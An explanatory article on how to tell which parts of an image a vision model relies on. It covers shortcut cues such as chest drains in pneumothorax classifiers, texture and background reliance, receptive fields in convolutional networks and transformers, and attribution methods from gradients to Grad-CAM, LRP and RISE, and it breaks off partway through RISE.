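# Inspecting which parts of an image a vision model relies on, and whether architecture can make this legible

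## What does it mean for an image model to use evidence?

An image model is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a decision about it, such as the label "dog", a diagnosis, or a written answer to a question. Almost all current image models are neural networks, whose internal numbers come from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote, so nobody can tell by reading the program which part of a picture a decision relied on. Interpretability researchers try to find this out, either by analysing a finished model or by building models whose structure makes it visible. This matters because a model can reach correct answers by relying on the wrong part of the picture, and then fail on pictures where that part is different.

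A well-known example involves chest X-rays of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors commonly treat with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on the X-ray. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether they had a drain and scored the two groups separately. The score was the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive image above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). It was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without.

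Four in five of the collapsed lungs in that test set had a chest drain, so the overall figure mostly described patients who had already been treated. A collapsed lung is usually benign once treated. The model was weakest on untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis is most dangerous because the condition can be fatal.

Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a cue like this, which predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives two more examples, pen marks next to skin lesions and the patient's position in COVID-19 X-rays. The drain problem also affects other networks. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* reports that, in a set of 3,062 X-rays from a single centre, drains and similar tubes could leave algorithms trained only on public data with no discriminative power in some subgroups. Pedersen,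 Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a much smaller gap in a newer model, 0.840 with drains against 0.812 without. However, some of their drain labels came from another classifier, and of five images they inspected by eye, three were labelled "no drain" but showed a drain.

### From pixels to a class score

Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, write a recognition model as $\hat{y} = g(f(\mathbf{x}))$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the image, $f$ is a large network (the backbone) that turns the image into features, and $g$ is a small final stage (the head) that turns the features into a prediction. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel. A feature is a number that the network computes from some of these and that tends to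 be high when a certain pattern is present, such as an edge or a patch of fur. The simplest head has a separate list of weights for each class. To score a class, it multiplies each feature by that class's weight for it and adds up the products. A last step usually converts the scores into confidences that sum to 1.

Most image models use one of two kinds of backbone. The first, a convolutional network, slides small filters, often 3 by 3 pixels, across the image and records how strongly each position matches each filter. The next layer slides its own filters over these records, and so on. The part of the image that can influence a feature is called its receptive field. It covers a few neighbouring pixels in an early layer and can cover most of the image in a late one. The X-ray networks above are convolutional.

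A vision transformer begins by cutting the image into square patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224-pixel image gives 14 × 14 = 196 of them. The network converts each patch into a vector, called a token, and adds information about the patch's position. Layers of self-attention then mix the tokens. For token $i$, a layer computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for every token $j$, with all weights non-negative and summing to 1, and forms

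$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j ,$$

where $v_j$ is a vector that the layer computes from token $j$. Any token can draw on any other from the first layer on. After a few layers, the token that began as the top-left patch may carry information about the bottom right.

A vision-language model (VLM) attaches such a backbone to a language model. A small connecting network converts the image tokens into vectors like those the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image tokens and the question together and produces its answer piece by piece. CLIP, an older design, scores how well an image and a sentence match but generates no text. MedCLIP, which Pedersen and colleagues studied, is a medical version.

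### Reliance is a matter of intervention

A model relies on a region of an image if changing the content of that region, while the rest of the image stays the same, changes the output. This definition has to come from outside the pipeline because nothing inside it marks a region as "used". All the pixels go in, and nearly all of them have some path to the output. The definition must also specify the replacement content, because a black square, a blur and a piece of healthy tissue are different changes and may have different effects.

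The drain figures given so far do not meet this standard. They are associations, which could also arise if patients with drains had larger collapses that were easier to see. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes an intervention that used a diffusion model (an image generator) to paint the collapsed lung out of X-rays that also showed a drain. One mask marked the area to change, and another marked the drain to be kept. The second mask was necessary because the generator had learned the same correlation as the classifiers, so an editing method without it could remove the drain along with the disease.

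Their classifier was right on 93.3% of ordinary test images. On the roughly 630 edited images, where the correct answer was always "no pneumothorax", it was right only 17.9% of the time and still reported a collapsed lung in about four cases out of five. The editing itself might have left traces that confused the network, so the researchers tested the same images on a second classifier, trained on other data to outline collapses and drains as well as to detect collapse. Its accuracy fell only from 93.7% to 81.7%, so editing traces can explain at most a small part of the first classifier's failure.

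The experiment shows only that the model did not need the collapse to produce its output and that the rest of the image was enough. Of what remained, the drain is by far the most likely cause, but removing the drain and keeping the collapse would have tested this directly. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) warns that an edited image can fulfil the request and still alter another finding or move a support device. If this goes unnoticed, the experimenter may attribute the effect of both changes to the requested one.

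### Three things that are easily mistaken for reliance

**Where information is present.** Researchers often test what information a network's internal features contain by training a small classifier, called a probe, on them. Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 probes at successive depths of MedCLIP's image backbone. Confidence on collapsed lungs stayed low through the first 13 blocks and then rose, which fits earlier findings that localised cues such as drains surface late. But a probe is trained separately and has its own weights, so it can use information that the model ignores. Suppose that a backbone produces two features, $z_1$ for the lung edge and $z_2$ for the drain, and that the model's head uses $z_1$ alone as its score. A probe can then recover the drain perfectly from $z_2$, even though the drain has no influence on the decision. A vector's position inside the network can also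 mislead, because the vector at one position can carry information about another. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) measured this effect, called leakage, in models including one for chest X-rays.

The attention weight $a_{ij}$ is the share of $v_j$ in a mixture. It doesn't measure how large $v_j$ is or what later layers do with the result. If one token has weight 0.9 and value 0, and another has weight 0.1 and value 10, the mixture is 1, and all of it comes from the token with the low weight.

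A vision model may or may not rely on the part of an image that a clinician would use, so this has to be tested. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) trained classifiers on full chest X-rays from the PadChest collection and tested them on images with parts removed. For all five conditions, the classifiers did better on images without the lungs than on images with only the lungs. With only the lungs visible, performance on three of the conditions was close to chance or below it. This is partly because one of the conditions was an enlarged heart, and the heart lies outside the lungs. Removing the lungs also leaves their outline visible. It is hard to explain the whole pattern this way, however, because classifiers trained and tested on images with the whole rectangle around the lungs removed still did well. The same procedure gave a more reassuring result on eye photographs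 for glaucoma, which clinicians diagnose from the optic disc. The AUC was 0.78 with only the disc visible and 0.58 with the disc removed.

### Faithful, plausible, legible

An explanation of a model's decision may be a heat map over the image, a highlighted box or a sentence. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) define faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's true decision-making process. For image regions, this means how closely the explanation matches the regions the model relies on. An explanation is plausible if it looks right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. If a classifier relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, a heat map centred on the drain is faithful but implausible. A heat map along the edge of the collapsed lung looks right to a person but is unfaithful, because the classifier doesn't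 rely on that region.

Confusing the two properties distorts measurement. A common test, the Pointing Game, counts how often the peak of a heat map falls inside the area that an annotator marked. *XBench* (2025) tested seven CLIP-style models on chest X-rays, and all of them scored below 50% on localisation for most findings. This poor result could mean that the models relied on the wrong places, or that they relied on the right ones and the maps failed to show it. A high score would be just as ambiguous, since a map can hit the annotated area for reasons unrelated to the model's decision.

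A model can easily write a plausible explanation without relying on the evidence it describes. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows four VLMs' answers for one X-ray with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "No". Its text correctly explained what a pneumothorax looks like, then stated that the lung fields appeared fully inflated. This model and one other never answered "Yes" in any of the test's 432 positive cases, so Qwen's answer is unlikely to depend on the sign its text describes. The study checks such models with an intervention, swapping the image to see whether the answer flips.

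Evidence use is legible when the explanation shows it faithfully and in a form that a person can read correctly, so a faithful explanation is not necessarily a legible one. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, compute sets of pixels with a precise causal meaning but explicitly do not claim that these are easier to interpret than other explanations. In their tests, the smallest set that preserves a model's label averaged about 4% of the image, and a small scatter of pixels may mean little to the person who has to act on it.

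### Two dogs

Even a perfectly faithful explanation needs a well-defined question. For example, an image might show one dog on the left and another on the right. A model computes evidence of 1 for "dog" in each region and outputs the maximum of the two values. Deleting a region sets its evidence to 0. The last column of the table shows, for comparison, a model that outputs the minimum instead, which might suit a label like "pair of dogs".

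| Image | Left | Right | Score: larger value | Score: smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Left dog deleted | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right dog deleted | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A region is necessary if removing it from the full image changes the output, and sufficient if it produces the output when shown alone. Suppose a model assigns the same value to each of two dogs in an image. If the model's score is the larger of the two values, each dog is sufficient and neither is necessary on its own, but removing both changes the score. If the score is the smaller value, each dog is necessary and neither is sufficient.

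Three ways of measuring how much the "larger value" model used each region give different results. Deleting one region at a time assigns the dogs 0 and 0. Showing one region at a time assigns them 1 and 1. Averaging the effect of adding each dog over both possible orders assigns them ½ and ½. All three pairs of numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The difficulty largely remains when the two values are not tied. If the evidence is 1 on the left and 0.9 on the right, the model copies its output straight from the left region, yet deleting that region lowers the score by only 0.1.

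Photographs often contain several separate regions that are each enough for a model to assign the same label. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) searched 3,923 photographs for non-overlapping regions that would each make a standard convolutional network return its original label. They found only one such region in just 333 photographs, though they counted regions even when the network's confidence in the label was very low. When they required at least 90% of the original confidence, 2,052 photographs had a single region, and nearly half still had two or more. One photograph of a tennis player, labelled "racket", had three sufficient regions. Two included part of the racket, while the third showed a piece of the player's shorts and produced slightly higher confidence (0.25 against about 0.23). An explanation tool that stops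 at one region could easily have returned part of the racket and missed that the shorts alone produced the same label.

A region that is sufficient for a label can stop being sufficient when more of the original picture is restored. Kelly and Chockler show a region that is sufficient for "ladybug", but restoring at most 20 more pixels of the same photograph changes the label to "adolescent newt". The whole photograph is again labelled "ladybug". Sufficiency is therefore relative to a particular background, which is black in their experiments.

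### The question an overseer needs answered

People want different things from an explanation. Elisha and colleagues point out that "why husky?" and "why husky and not shih-tzu?" call for different maps of the same image. A surgeon choosing between two suspicious spots needs to know every region that is sufficient for the model's output, and where it is. An overseer, who has to decide whether to trust the model at all, seldom cares which of two dogs the model based its label on. The overseer needs to know whether the output would change if the evidence that should determine it were removed, and whether anything that shouldn't determine it could produce the same output without that evidence.

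As the two-dog arithmetic shows, deleting one feature can fail to reveal that a model relies on it. Suppose that a chest X-ray model outputs the larger of a lung value and a drain value, and that a treated patient scores 1 on both. Deleting the drain leaves the output at 1, so a reviewer who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the drain. The output also stays at 1 when the collapse is painted out, which shows that the drain alone is enough. The model would therefore give a false alarm for every patient whose lung has healed while the drain is still in place. Ordinary test sets contain few such patients. In the collection that Pérez-García and colleagues used, 1% of the images showed a drain without a collapsed lung, and the test portion had 16 of them.

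## How do image models combine local detail with the whole scene?

A chest drain and a collapsed lung can lie far apart on an X-ray. For both to affect one score, the network has to combine information from the two places. A convolutional network does this gradually, over many layers, whereas a vision transformer can do it in the first layer. This difference affects what a person can conclude from the position of an internal feature. The information a trained model relies on also depends heavily on its training, so it has to be measured.

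### How a receptive field grows

In a stack of convolutional layers with 3 by 3 filters that move one pixel at a time, a first-layer feature depends on a square of the image 3 pixels wide. A second-layer feature combines nine neighbouring first-layer features, and the outer ones reach one pixel further on each side, so it depends on a square 5 pixels wide. Each further layer adds two pixels, which gives a width of $2n+1$ after $n$ layers. Covering an image 224 pixels wide would therefore take 112 layers.

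Designers speed this up with layers whose filters move two pixels at a time. The resulting grid of features is half as wide, so one step on it corresponds to two pixels of the image, and each later 3 by 3 layer adds four pixels instead of two. In general, if layer $\ell$ has filters of width $k_\ell$ that move in steps of $s_\ell$, the receptive field has width

$$r_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + (k_\ell - 1)\, s_1 s_2 \cdots s_{\ell-1}, \qquad r_0 = 1 .$$

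Pixels within a receptive field influence the feature very unevenly. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain this by the number of paths from a pixel to the feature. With two 3 by 3 layers, the central pixel has nine paths and a corner pixel has one. With three layers the ratio is 49 to 1. If all the filter weights are equal, influence is proportional to the number of paths, and as layers are added its profile approaches a bell curve with standard deviation

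$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}} .$$

For 20 layers of 3 by 3 filters, $\sigma$ is about 3.7 pixels. Along each axis, roughly 95% of the influence comes from the middle 15 pixels of a receptive field 41 pixels wide. Increasing the depth to 80 layers widens the receptive field to 161 pixels but only doubles $\sigma$.

Luo and colleagues call the region with non-negligible influence on a feature its effective receptive field. In a network they trained to outline objects in street scenes, the top features had a receptive field of 505 by 505 pixels, but the effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 after it. The two effective sizes come from derivatives, which measure the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, so they may not match the effect of replacing a whole region. They also describe single features. Many convolutional classifiers average their last features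 over all positions before computing class scores, so a score can combine evidence from opposite corners of the image even if no single feature does.

### Global information from the first layer

In the vision transformer from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), each token can draw on the whole image from the first layer, rather than gradually over many layers. The usual design adds a class token to the 196 patch tokens of a 224-pixel image. This token starts out the same for every image and gathers information for the final prediction. Each layer has several attention heads (unrelated to the head that scores classes), which run in parallel and have their own learned parameters. Each head computes how much each of the 197 tokens draws on every token, including itself, which makes 38,809 weights.

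A head can be local or global, depending on how far away the tokens it draws on are. If $p_i$ is the position of patch $i$, the average distance for that patch is

$$d_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, \lVert p_i - p_j \rVert .$$

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, averaged this distance over 5,000 images. In transformers trained on about 300 million images, the lowest layers had both local and global heads, and the highest layers had only global ones. In transformers trained only on ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, the lower layers did not learn to attend locally, and the larger models were much less accurate. Local processing in early layers therefore seems useful, and a transformer needs a lot of data to learn what a convolutional network has built in.

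The order also depends on the training task. *Teaching Matters* (2022) found only global heads in the last layers of transformers trained with labels or on CLIP's task of matching images with text. Transformers trained to reconstruct hidden parts of an image kept a mixture of local and global heads in those layers.

Attention distance depends only on the attention weights, so Raghu and colleagues also used derivatives to measure effective receptive fields. The fields of a ResNet, a standard type of convolutional network, grew slowly and stayed local, while those of the transformer became much more global about halfway through. Each patch token still depended strongly on its own patch, because skip connections add a layer's input to its output and so preserve the token's earlier content. In the final block, patch tokens were still most similar to the image content at their own position.

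### When a feature's location and its evidence come apart

A feature that is strong at one token may not describe that part of the image. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) tested this on CLIP's image transformer in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that express each token as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and treated each entry as a candidate feature. For each feature in each image, they computed an instance-specific effective receptive field, a map that scores every patch by its contribution to that feature's value.

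A feature was sometimes strongest in one part of an image while its map highlighted another. One feature, which Kim and colleagues named "Despair", was strongest at a patch of irrelevant background, while the map highlighted spilled pills. Another, in a late layer, was strongest at seemingly arbitrary places, but its maps highlighted three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. The researchers report that such mismatches are rare in early layers, where they mostly involve the class token, and more common in late ones.

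In their quantitative test, they added patches to a blank canvas and recorded how quickly the feature returned to its original value. In most layers, it returned faster when they added patches in the order given by the map than when they started with the patches where the feature was strongest. This supports using the maps to identify which patches are sufficient for a feature. The claim about early and late layers rests mainly on selected examples.

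The finding is compatible with that of Raghu and colleagues, who compared whole token vectors, because a vector can resemble its own patch overall and still contain some features from elsewhere in the image. In a chest X-ray model, a strong feature at the lung's edge would therefore be weak evidence that the lung's edge produced it.

### Texture or shape?

Access to the whole image doesn't guarantee that a model uses large structures such as an object's outline. In the 2010s many researchers assumed that convolutional networks combine edges into parts and parts into objects. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), using images in which shape and texture indicated different objects. They made images such as a cat with an elephant's skin using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another.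 People and networks then assigned each of 1,280 such images to one of 16 categories.

Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time, and three other convolutional networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. These percentages exclude a substantial fraction of answers, from both people and networks, that matched neither cue.

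Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on these images. Its share of shape answers was 81%. The architecture could therefore use shape, but ordinary ImageNet training did little to require it. BagNets, which are networks restricted to small patches, also reached high accuracy on ordinary ImageNet.

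For several years the texture bias of convolutional networks was close to received wisdom. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute it with three criticisms of the experiment:

- The texture pictures contained more than texture. A "chair texture" made of many chairs also carries colour and pieces of chair outline.
- Style transfer covered the background as well as the object, so the texture cue took up more of the image than the shape cue. This favours texture in a network that pools evidence over all positions.
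- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have nudged them towards shape.

They also object to the inference itself. When two cues conflict, the model may follow one simply because it is more conspicuous. As in the two-dog example, removing the stronger cue may hardly change the score if the other is almost as strong.

Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They took 50 photographs in each of 16 categories. To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, disrupted local shape as well. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose its category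 from a written list. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unaltered images.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
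| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP's vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The two manipulations were not equally strong, which may explain part of the gap between 80% and 28% for the basic ResNet-50. In the researchers' checks with nearly the same settings, the smoothing filter left about 52% of measured texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of measured shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces.

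Other comparisons are more reliable. Shuffling preserves the texture inside each piece, so a network that needed only texture should have done well on shuffled images, but the basic ResNet-50 did not. People and models were also tested on the same altered images, so the gap between 28% and 76% is a real difference in robustness to that change. Modern training closed much of this gap without changing the architecture, although some of its techniques resemble the test's manipulations.

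The features a model relies on also depend on the type of image. Burgert and colleagues found that most ResNet-50s trained from scratch on medical images depended strongly on colour, while models for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture. The texture result is plausible, since fields and housing estates look much like textures from above. "Texture bias" is therefore better understood as a result of particular data and training than as a fixed property of convolutional networks.

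### The Backgrounds Challenge

A model can rely on an object's surroundings as well as its shape and texture. To measure this, *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-9, a set of test images that groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and recombines their objects and backgrounds. The dataset was released with a public competition, the Backgrounds Challenge.

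A simple comparison of original photographs with objects on new backgrounds would be misleading, because cutting and pasting leaves traces that can lower accuracy by themselves. Xiao and colleagues therefore pasted the objects in both conditions. In one, called Mixed-Same, the new background comes from another image of the same class. In the other, Mixed-Rand, it comes from an image of a random class. Their measure is

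$$\text{BG-gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{Mixed-Same}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{Mixed-Rand}} .$$

A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet scored 82.3% and 76.3%, a gap of 6.0 points. Another trained only on the nine classes scored 89.9% and 75.6%, a gap of 14.3 points. Across all the networks tested, the gap was 6 to 14 points after ImageNet training and 13 to 22 after nine-class training. Xiao and colleagues tried to explain the difference by ImageNet's finer classes and larger size, but neither accounted for much of it.

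An average gap can hide large effects on individual images. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made a network output the background's class instead of the object's. In another analysis, a network classified about 35% of the images correctly in the original photograph but incorrectly when the object was placed on a random background.

The gap also doesn't measure how well a model can classify from the background alone. In more accurate ImageNet models, the background alone tended to be sufficient for the right label more often, yet the gap tended to be smaller, meaning that a wrong background misled these models less when the object was visible.

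In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) varied backgrounds on a graded scale instead of using only matching or random ones. They ranked ImageNet's 1,000 classes by how differently ten trained classifiers represent them, then pasted objects onto backgrounds from increasingly distant classes. Accuracy fell with distance in all 35 models they tested, including CLIP, dropping by about 9 to 19 percentage points from the closest pairings to the most distant. Six representative models given only the background, with the object painted out, still named the exact class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

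The smooth decline depends on how one measures distance. It also appeared with distances based on several independently trained vision models, but distances based on word meanings or a dictionary hierarchy gave curves with different shapes. For some backgrounds, more often human surroundings, accuracy rose as the background became less related to the object.

Bersch and colleagues also examined a vision transformer's errors. In most of the additional errors on distant backgrounds, few patch tokens carried evidence for the object's class. In a smaller group, many patch tokens carried this evidence but the final prediction was still wrong. The class token moved towards the right class in earlier layers, then away from it in the last layer. The right class was among the model's top five in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that sometimes swapped the top two classes, based partly on how compactly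 their supporting patches clustered, corrected 4,277 of these errors but made 456 correct predictions wrong. The researchers tuned the rule on the same images and do not claim to have found the cause. Still, the errors show that evidence for an object can be present in many places inside a model and have too little effect on its output.

### When is context legitimate evidence?

Image models can benefit from using the background, as people do. *Context in object detection* (2025) notes that surroundings help people infer what a partly hidden object is and help a program narrow down where to search. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) object to calling all correlations between objects and backgrounds "spurious". In one of their examples, CLIP labelled a tight crop of a car "plug" with 46% confidence, but labelled the full image "car" with 80%.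 In another, it correctly labelled a crop of an apple with 99% confidence, but labelled the full image "tennis ball" with 89%.

Probability theory gives one way to describe the difference. Let $o$ be the appearance of the object and $b$ the background. If the two are independent once the class is known, the odds between classes $A$ and $B$ are

$$\frac{P(A \mid o,b)}{P(B \mid o,b)} = \frac{P(o \mid A)}{P(o \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A \mid b)}{P(B \mid b)} .$$

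Suppose a street scene favours "car" over "plug" by 20 to 1, and a blurred object favours "plug" by 2 to 1. The combined odds are 10 to 1 for "car", so the context has helped. If the object were clear and favoured "plug" by 1,000 to 1, the same context would leave odds of 50 to 1 for "plug". Context used this way matters most when the object is hard to recognise.

A model may give the background more weight than the formula allows, so that the background overrides a clear object, as seems to have happened with the apple. The background odds learned in training may also not hold where people use the model, and no weighting of the evidence can fix wrong odds. For example, Janouskova and colleagues show a cheetah after snowfall in South Africa, where the snow would point towards a snow leopard.

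Removing the background avoids both problems but also discards useful context. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on randomly paired objects and backgrounds, its accuracy on such pairs rose by 17.3 points, but it did worse on ordinary photographs. Janouskova and colleagues try to keep the benefit of context by classifying the full image and crops of likely objects separately. Their method then chooses between the answers using the model's confidence and a detector's score for how object-like each crop is. They report accuracy close to that of the better option on a wide range of datasets. But the method doesn't measure whether the context is appropriate, so it can still choose a confident answer based on a misleading background.

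Whether a model should rely on a cue also depends on what the model is for. A chest drain is direct evidence for a model that has to say whether a patient has been treated for a collapsed lung, but a shortcut for one meant to find collapses that doctors have missed. Changing the image can show that either model relies on the drain, but not whether that reliance is a fault.

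## What do explanation maps calculate?

Pérez-García and colleagues could test whether a model relied on chest drains because they already suspected it. An attribution map is meant to help when nobody knows yet which cue to suspect. It gives each pixel or patch a number, called its attribution, for how much it contributed to one output, and is usually drawn as a heat map. The many methods for calculating attributions often give conflicting results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that both put the features in the same order. Much of this disagreement arises because the methods calculate different quantities.

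### Gradients, at one point and along a path

Let $f(x)$ be the score that a model gives one class for the image $x$. If the model simply multiplied each pixel by a weight and added up the products, the size of a weight would show how much its pixel mattered. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this idea to deep networks. Close to a given image, a network behaves approximately like such a weighted sum, with the derivatives of the class score as its weights. Their map is

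$$M_i = \left| \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \right| ,$$

and for colour images they take the largest value over the three colour channels. The map shows which pixels would change the class score most if they changed very slightly. Because of the absolute value, it doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise the score or lower it.

A large change to a pixel can affect the output very differently from the tiny change that a gradient measures. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-pixel example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $x$ is the pixel's value. ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves others unchanged. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays at 1. The gradient at $x=2$ is therefore 0, even though setting the pixel to 0 would reduce the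 output from 1 to 0. Gradients can similarly be close to 0 when a network has more than enough evidence for a class.

Their alternative, integrated gradients, needs a second image $x'$ for comparison, called the baseline, which is often completely black. It adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

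In the example with baseline 0, the line passes through the points $2\alpha$. The output's slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. The gradient of 0 and the attribution of 1 are both correct, because a tiny change to the pixel has no effect but the change from 0 to 2 accounts for the whole output.

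For a real network, the integral has to be approximated, which takes about 20 to 300 gradient calculations according to Sundararajan and colleagues. With a black baseline, most of these calculations use dimmed copies of the image, so the result also depends on how the network responds to images other than the one being explained.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. For each feature $k$, this layer has a grid $A^k$ of the feature's values at different positions. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over the $Z$ positions of the grid to get one weight per feature, then adds up the weighted grids:

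$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{p} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{p}}, \qquad L_p = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_p \Big) .$$

The map shows where the image has strong features that, on average across all positions, raise the class score. The ReLU removes evidence against the class. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the grid has 14 by 14 positions, so the map is coarse and has to be enlarged to fit the image.

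Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients can highlight places that the network ignores. Suppose one feature has value 1 on both the left and the right, and the rest of the network uses only the left value. The gradient is 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so the average is ½, and Grad-CAM gives both sides ½. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) avoids this by multiplying each value by the gradient at its own position, which gives 1 on the left and 0 on the right.

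Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested both methods on a network whose output could not depend on the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, because they had permanently set some of its connections to zero. The network still had the correct ImageNet class among its top five predictions for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4% for an unrestricted version. They then made 100 test images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the invisible strip.

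A map's intensity here is the square root of the sum of its squared values. On average, the invisible strip had 22.7% of the whole map's intensity with Grad-CAM and 0% with HiResCAM. A uniform map would give about 49%, so Grad-CAM did favour the visible part, but it still highlighted pixels that could not have affected the model's output.

However, HiResCAM's maps were blank over the lower 61% of every image, although only the lowest 24% was invisible to the network. Features higher in the grid have receptive fields that extend down into the blank area above that 24%, so pixels there could influence the output and still get an attribution of 0. HiResCAM correctly shows the positions of the features the network used, but the evidence may be elsewhere, as Kim, Han and Kwak found for CLIP.

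### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and divides it among the features of the last layer, then divides each feature's share among the features of the layer before, and so on down to the pixels. In a basic version, feature $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j ,$$

where $a_i$ is its value, $w_{ij}$ is the weight with which it enters feature $j$ of the next layer, and $R_j$ is the share that $j$ received. The total stays the same from layer to layer. The map therefore shows how the class score divides up if every feature passes its share back in proportion to what it received.

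This division depends on the network's internal calculations as well as on the function it computes. If a network adds two pixels, $x_1 + x_2$, and both are 1, the rule gives each an attribution of 1. A second network first computes $h_1 = x_1 + 1$ and $h_2 = x_2$, then outputs $h_1 + h_2 - 1$. The two networks give the same output for every image. But when both pixels are 1, $h_1$ is 2 and $h_2$ is 1, so the rule divides the second network's output of 2 into 4/3 for the first pixel and 2/3 for the second.

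Sundararajan and colleagues criticise LRP for this and call the missing property implementation invariance. The objection is serious if the map is meant to measure reliance, because two networks that respond identically to every change in the image rely on the same regions and should get the same map. The size of the problem depends on the network and the version of the rule. For ReLU networks without added constants like the 1 in the example, Sarpong and Commey note that a common variant of LRP reduces to the gradient multiplied by the pixel value.

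### Methods that hide parts of the image

The remaining methods only need the model's outputs. Occlusion, which *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied to convolutional networks, covers one region $r$ at a time and records how far the class score falls:

$$O_r = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } r) .$$

Removing one region and leaving the rest of the image in place shows how much the model's output drops without that region. For the model from the first section, which outputs the larger of two dogs' evidence values, the drop is 0 for each dog because the other dog still gives the same value.

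RISE, from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hides many regions at once. It multiplies the image by thousands of random masks $m$, whose values are 1 where the image stays visible and 0 where it turns black. A pixel's attribution is the average class score over the masks that leave it visible:

$$S_i = \mathbb{E}\big[ f(x \odot m) \mid m_i = 1 \big] .$$

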